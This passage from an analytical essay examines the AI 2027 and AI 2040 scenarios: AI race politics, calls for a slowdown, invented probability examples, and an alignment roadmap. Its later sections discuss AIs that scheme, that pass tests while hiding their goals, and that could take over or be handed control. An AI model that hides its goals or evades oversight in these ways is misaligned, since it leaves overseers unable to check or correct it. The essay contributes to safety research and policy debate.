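The authors have largely accepted the objection. One of them replied to Harms's post that the race had looked more neck-and-neck over the previous six months, but still thought it reasonable to expect one company to regain a lead of a couple of months, less than the scenario's minimum of three. By August 2026 Lifland told AXRP that a close race was definitely more likely, and that the team could probably have foreseen it. OpenAI had seemed to be ahead when they started writing in early 2024, mostly because it had begun using large amounts of computing power before the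 others. By the time that changed, a rewrite would have affected the whole story.

Lifland thinks a close race would have some benefits. Companies that distrust each other would race harder, but the public might see new models sooner after they were built, and a single company would be less likely to end up with all the power.

### Whether anyone would choose to slow down

If rivals are only weeks apart, a pause of this length has to bind all of them, which probably requires a government. Harms has little confidence in the leaders who would make that decision or in treaties between them. Harms agreed with one reader that people should shut down a superintelligence until they know whether it is aligned, but did not expect most people to do so, because the superintelligence could make them rich. The same reader had predicted that decision makers would become more rigorous as the stakes became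 obvious. Harms offered an even bet that Congress would pass no law seriously addressing existential risks from AI in the next 30 months, adding "I would love to be wrong". The 30 months, counted from the April 2025 post, end in about October 2027.

In July 2026, AI company employees themselves called for government help in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, and the number later reached 1,171. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a call to slow down, but the signatories asked only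 for the means to do so. They gave the same reason as Harms for doubting that one company would pause alone, which is that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to.

The chief executives went further on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace and the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Donald Trump rejected it two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His remark resembles a line in the Race ending, where OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Congress was in no hurry to act either.

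On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Amodei (2026) asked for binding rules at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants a law that slows development. His proposal includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. This wait is about as long as the pause in the Slowdown ending. A legal wait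 would apply to all the American companies at once, so none would lose ground to another, and the President would not have to close anyone's project.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Amodei is proposing rules for frontier AI, so the strength of Sacks's objection depends largely on which models a law would count as frontier AI.

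By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Harms is ahead on the bet. About ten months remain, most of them under the Congress that takes office in January 2027.

The companies have behaved better than AI 2027 depicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise that keeps the company at almost full speed. In 2026 the real chief executives asked for limits before any vote or leaked memo forced them to. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks. That is a real sacrifice when rivals may be less than two months behind, but it is only half as long as a three-month pause, and it did not take existing models out of use.

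The real President has been less willing to intervene than the one in the Slowdown ending. However, the fictional President acts after a leaked memo about a rogue AI has caused a public backlash, and the real one has not faced a comparable shock.

A law of the kind Amodei wants would not bind China. Amodei welcomed a hotline the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents, but Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). AI 2027 also depicts little cooperation between the two countries. American officials ignore China's approaches in August 2027, and in the Race ending they turn down a pause treaty even though China offers unprecedented concessions. In the Slowdown ending, the two countries reach a deal only in July 2028, after their superintelligences have negotiated it. Harms's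 doubts about treaties are a bigger problem for the later scenario AI 2040, where the two governments agree to slow down while people are still in charge.

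## How to write an alignment assumption into a scenario

Scenario writers can deal with most uncertainties by choosing a value near the middle of the range. If they put human-level AI in 2027, a reader who expects it in 2030 can move the dates and keep most of the story. Alignment has much less middle ground, because the superintelligence either pursues the goals its developers intended or pursues others. Nearly everything afterwards in the story depends on which outcome the writers choose.

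Choosing the most likely outcome at every step doesn't work well either. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will never include it, although the chance of at least one such event in five years is about 84%. On the biggest questions, including misalignment, the AI 2027 team tried to depict what they thought most likely, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For the Slowdown ending, they assumed success and asked what it would look like.

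Readers can easily miss that switch. Lifland said that some fixated on the year 2027 or were annoyed that it was not the team's median. Others wanted advice. Mowshowitz reports the criticism that AI 2027 laid out two futures without a practical path to the good one, and describes the Slowdown ending as "more like a hail mary pass" than a strategy.

### What one figure can change

An invented example shows how much depends on the alignment assumption. Suppose a good ending requires leaders to slow down, alignment to work once they have, and the resulting arrangement to hold. Leaving out any chance that things go well without a slowdown:

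chance of a good ending = chance leaders slow down × chance alignment then works × chance the arrangement holds

Multiplying 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 gives 14%. Someone who agrees about the politics but lowers the middle figure to 0.05 gets 1.75%. Even if leaders were certain to slow down and the arrangement were certain to hold, that total would rise only to 5%, still below 14%.

The same figure can also change which plan looks best. The next table, also invented, compares a short pause with a ten-year slowdown that leaders are less likely to accept or maintain.

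| | Short pause | Ten-year slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders slow down | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The arrangement holds | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Optimist: alignment works | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Optimist: good ending | 14% | 4% |
| Pessimist: alignment works | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Pessimist: good ending | 1.75% | 2.5% |

The optimist and the pessimist agree on every political figure, yet the optimist should prefer the short pause and the pessimist the long slowdown.

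### AI 2040 and its alternatives

The team's next scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, went online on 9 July 2026, according to Timewell (2026). The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the scenario's authors as Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

Plan A is meant as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement presents it as the least bad plan the group knows of. Alexander, who rewrote some sections, calls it "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. They audit data centres, track the supply of chips and make AI research public. Developers still move quickly to AIs as capable as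 top human experts before pausing.

Harms wanted writers to label their exercises in hope, and this one is labeled on its front page. That does not show that Harms's post prompted the change.

Other plans include Plan B, in which the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading company spends its lead on safety, which Mowshowitz considers roughly the AI 2027 scenario with a bit more awareness. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and Plan S is a full shutdown of development.

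One author wrote in the comments on the AI Futures Project announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The team's main worry about Plan S is that treaties don't last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* cites the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after thirty years, and argues that if the race is going to resume, it should resume early and under good conditions. The summary also quotes the team on what would change their recommendation. They say readers should prefer Plan S if they think the deal would be stable and that building more capable AIs early would add little safety or too much danger, and Plan A if they think the deal would be unstable and that building those AIs early would be safe and useful. Stating these conditions is more helpful than giving only a recommendation, because a reader who disagrees about alignment can see which plan to support.

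### The alignment roadmap

Greenblatt and Larsen wrote a supplementary roadmap for how a company might align its AIs. It mainly covers Plan C, which assumes that a responsible company leads its rivals by 1–12 months and will give up several months of that lead for safety. OpenBrain is in much the same position after its committee votes to slow down. They call the roadmap a very rough draft and warn that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". Larsen had helped write the Slowdown ending, in which a similar plan succeeds.

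The roadmap has four phases:

| Phase | When it starts | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Develops safety methods while AIs are too weak to be a major danger themselves |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AIs make AI research labour about three times as productive | Guards against AIs that may be plotting, and gets useful safety work out of them |
| Pause | AIs are capable enough to take over the research | Spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy |
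| After the handoff | The company puts the AIs in charge | Lets AIs build their successors and deal with outside threats |

The pause starts when AIs could automate both AI research and ongoing safety work if they were aligned. Larsen guessed, with little confidence, that such AIs would speed up AI research by 5 to 100 times. Safer-1 and Safer-2 in AI 2027 both fall within that range. A company that paused earlier would have weaker AIs to help with safety work, while one that paused later might be unable to contain its AIs.

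In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt recommends handing over to AIs only a little above the minimum capability needed, because more capable AIs are more likely to be scheming (secretly working against their overseers) and their work is harder for people to check. Even AIs no cleverer than top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies instead to build more capable AIs too quickly, and to hand over too late because they want to keep people involved.

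Before the handoff, the company has to establish that it can trust its own tests, because a scheming AI would behave well in any test it recognized. Under the roadmap, researchers study AIs they have caught scheming or built to resemble schemers, hoping the results apply to AIs that hide their scheming better. If the company can rule out scheming, the remaining problem is closer to ordinary machine learning. Researchers write tests that resemble the real work, train the AI on some, and hold back others from different fields to see whether the good behaviour carries over.

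The AIs also have to do good work where nobody can check the answer, as in strategy and the more philosophical parts of alignment research. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that a lack of this ability will delay the handoff. Their best guess is that the AIs should be corrigible, the property Harms thought the humans in AI 2027 had neglected.

The first AIs in charge only have to be aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so, a condition Greenblatt calls the "Basin of Good Deference". Given a good start, he tentatively puts their chance of managing the risks above 90%, with perhaps a month of lead time. But his post mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming, which he considers a large part of the difficulty. His estimate applies to later successors, such as Safer-3 and Safer-4, and is little evidence of whether a company could get a trustworthy Safer-2.

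The roadmap also plans for the possibility that a method doesn't work or works too slowly. Researchers could then turn to approaches they have good reason to trust without repeated testing. The roadmap describes readable reasoning, OpenBrain's main method in the Slowdown ending, as the most promising of these, so here it is closer to a fallback. A method could also fail while appearing to work, and the company would then have no reason to change its plan.

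If the company catches an AI scheming, the roadmap advises caution about training the behaviour away, for much the same reason that Harms distrusts selecting models that seem safe. Greenblatt and Larsen allow exceptions, for example when the company has many different ways to detect the problem or is desperate.

### How readers responded

Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen, but doubted it would work as written. His main reason was that he expected people working with AIs to settle on wrong answers about alignment. He hoped instead that the attempt would produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thought "has a shot". He could imagine this happening if humanity were especially competent and lucky.

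His two views are in some tension. If people accept a wrong answer, they won't see much evidence of failure, and leaders will have little reason to stop. The switch to Plan S requires failures that are obvious and early enough to survive. A ten-year slowdown gives people more time to notice them than OpenBrain had, but more time does not help much with an AI that can hide its goals.

Mowshowitz agrees with another commentator that the case for Plan A requires alignment to be hard enough to need such a plan and easy enough to solve before the deal collapses. Soares thinks it is probably too hard. Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of the plan, argued that alignment has improved along with capabilities and should continue to, because customers want products they can control. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, though not in three months. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change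 the ending*, a summary of an interview he gave in July 2026, notes that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. It also quotes his overall forecast: "No, we are not going to solve these problems in time." This forecast is consistent with his recommending Plan A, because he doesn't expect governments to do everything he recommends.

Richard Ngo, whom the team had paid to criticize drafts, objected to the scenario's form in the essay *Selective Optimism*. Ngo described AI 2040 as an optimistic forecast in which readers can't easily tell what the authors want from what they included for realism. The main example is the handover of control to AIs in 2040, a year after people begin to trust them and two years after the story calls alignment a science. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover and couldn't tell whether the authors liked this pace or merely considered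 anything slower unrealistic. Ngo also worried that a safety group that publishes a fast timetable makes slower ones look politically impossible, and suggested removing the dates of events after the deal.

Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Mowshowitz says the authors would prefer a slower handover. Ngo had also argued that treating a race between the United States and China as the default could make such a race more likely. Larsen answered that people in Washington already talk in those terms.

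The supplement answers Ngo's question for readers who open it, but many people will know AI 2040 only from its title or a short news item. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of story needs dates and that critics would have mocked one without them. That seems right, and it makes labels within the story more important.

In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, people divide up space under rules that include bans on torture and slavery, and advanced AIs may have to work out exactly what those rules cover. A reader questioned how far the story could rely on AIs for such problems. One author replied in the comments that AIs might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all of them, but agreed that making AIs that competent could be very difficult and might not happen by default. The author wished that the team had "written (and thought) about this more carefully". Plan A mostly relies on many people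 having years with AIs of about human level, and the author hopes they will make progress in that time. The roadmap describes philosophical competence as a likely bottleneck, so this is a large assumption to leave to hope, even with ten years available.

### Modelling the chance of alignment

One possible remedy is a numerical model of alignment, which AI 2027 lacked. Lifland told AXRP that he had worked on a very simple one, possibly for the team's next scenario. In it, the chance of alignment depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment, relative to what it would use to advance capabilities at full speed. It also depends on how well the company's leaders and alignment team make decisions.

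He also described a more elaborate version that would simulate the story step by step, tracking the AI's goals, the test results, whether people catch the AI misbehaving, and what they believe about its goals. Outcomes would depend partly on chance, and the modeller could run the simulation many times.

Lifland doubted that this would be useful without what he called the core module, which would specify the goals a particular training process could produce and how much each intervention changes their likelihood. Nobody has a good version of this module. He thought he would start from one concrete training process rather than from every possible goal, but he had not tried because it seemed very hard.

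In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain devotes much more of its computing power to alignment, and its leaders start making better decisions. Lifland's simple model could take both changes as inputs, but to turn them into a probability, its builder would have to assume either that more training and testing corrects the AI's goals or that it mainly hides the bad ones. Harms and the AI 2027 team would probably disagree about this, and the model's result would reflect whichever assumption was chosen.

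### What scenario writers can do

Without such a model, writers can still make their assumptions easier to see by labeling each hope where it enters the story. AI 2027's disclaimers come before and after the Slowdown ending, but the most hopeful step is in the middle, in January 2028, when OpenBrain finds a training method that works. An admission there that nobody knows of such a method would be hard to miss. A label on the front page, like AI 2040's, covers the whole story but doesn't answer Ngo's question about which parts are hopes.

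Scenario writers should also give a probability, even a rough one, and state the assumptions behind it. Lifland said the AI 2027 authors had different probabilities of things going well in the Slowdown ending. If they had printed the range beside the ending, Harms could have replied with a number, and readers would know how much the two sides disagreed. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Each figure assumes that the world is already following that plan. Greenblatt also says that Plan A is unlikely, so a reader who took 7% as the overall risk would be badly misled.

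Technical luck and political luck need separate treatment, because a story can easily make them arrive together, as AI 2027 does:

| | Alignment works | Alignment fails |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain slows down | Slowdown ending | No ending |
| OpenBrain carries on | No ending | Race ending |

MIRI's researchers worry mostly about the top right-hand corner, where people make the responsible choice and lose anyway. In the first invented example, that outcome has a 30% chance (0.5 × 0.6), about twice that of the good ending. The vote therefore doesn't decide everything, though a reader could easily conclude that it does.

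Writers should therefore include a branch in which the fix fails. AI 2040 partly does this by considering what happens if China cheats or if regulators approve a flawed safety case. Its shorter plans are less complete, and the Plan S sketch, according to its author, trails off without reaching a definite outcome. For AI 2027, the missing branch could begin in April 2028 with the same sound-looking safety case and divided staff, but with a misaligned Safer-4. The authors would then have to decide what evidence could have revealed the misalignment in time, and whether anyone at OpenBrain would have acted on it with DeepCent so close behind.
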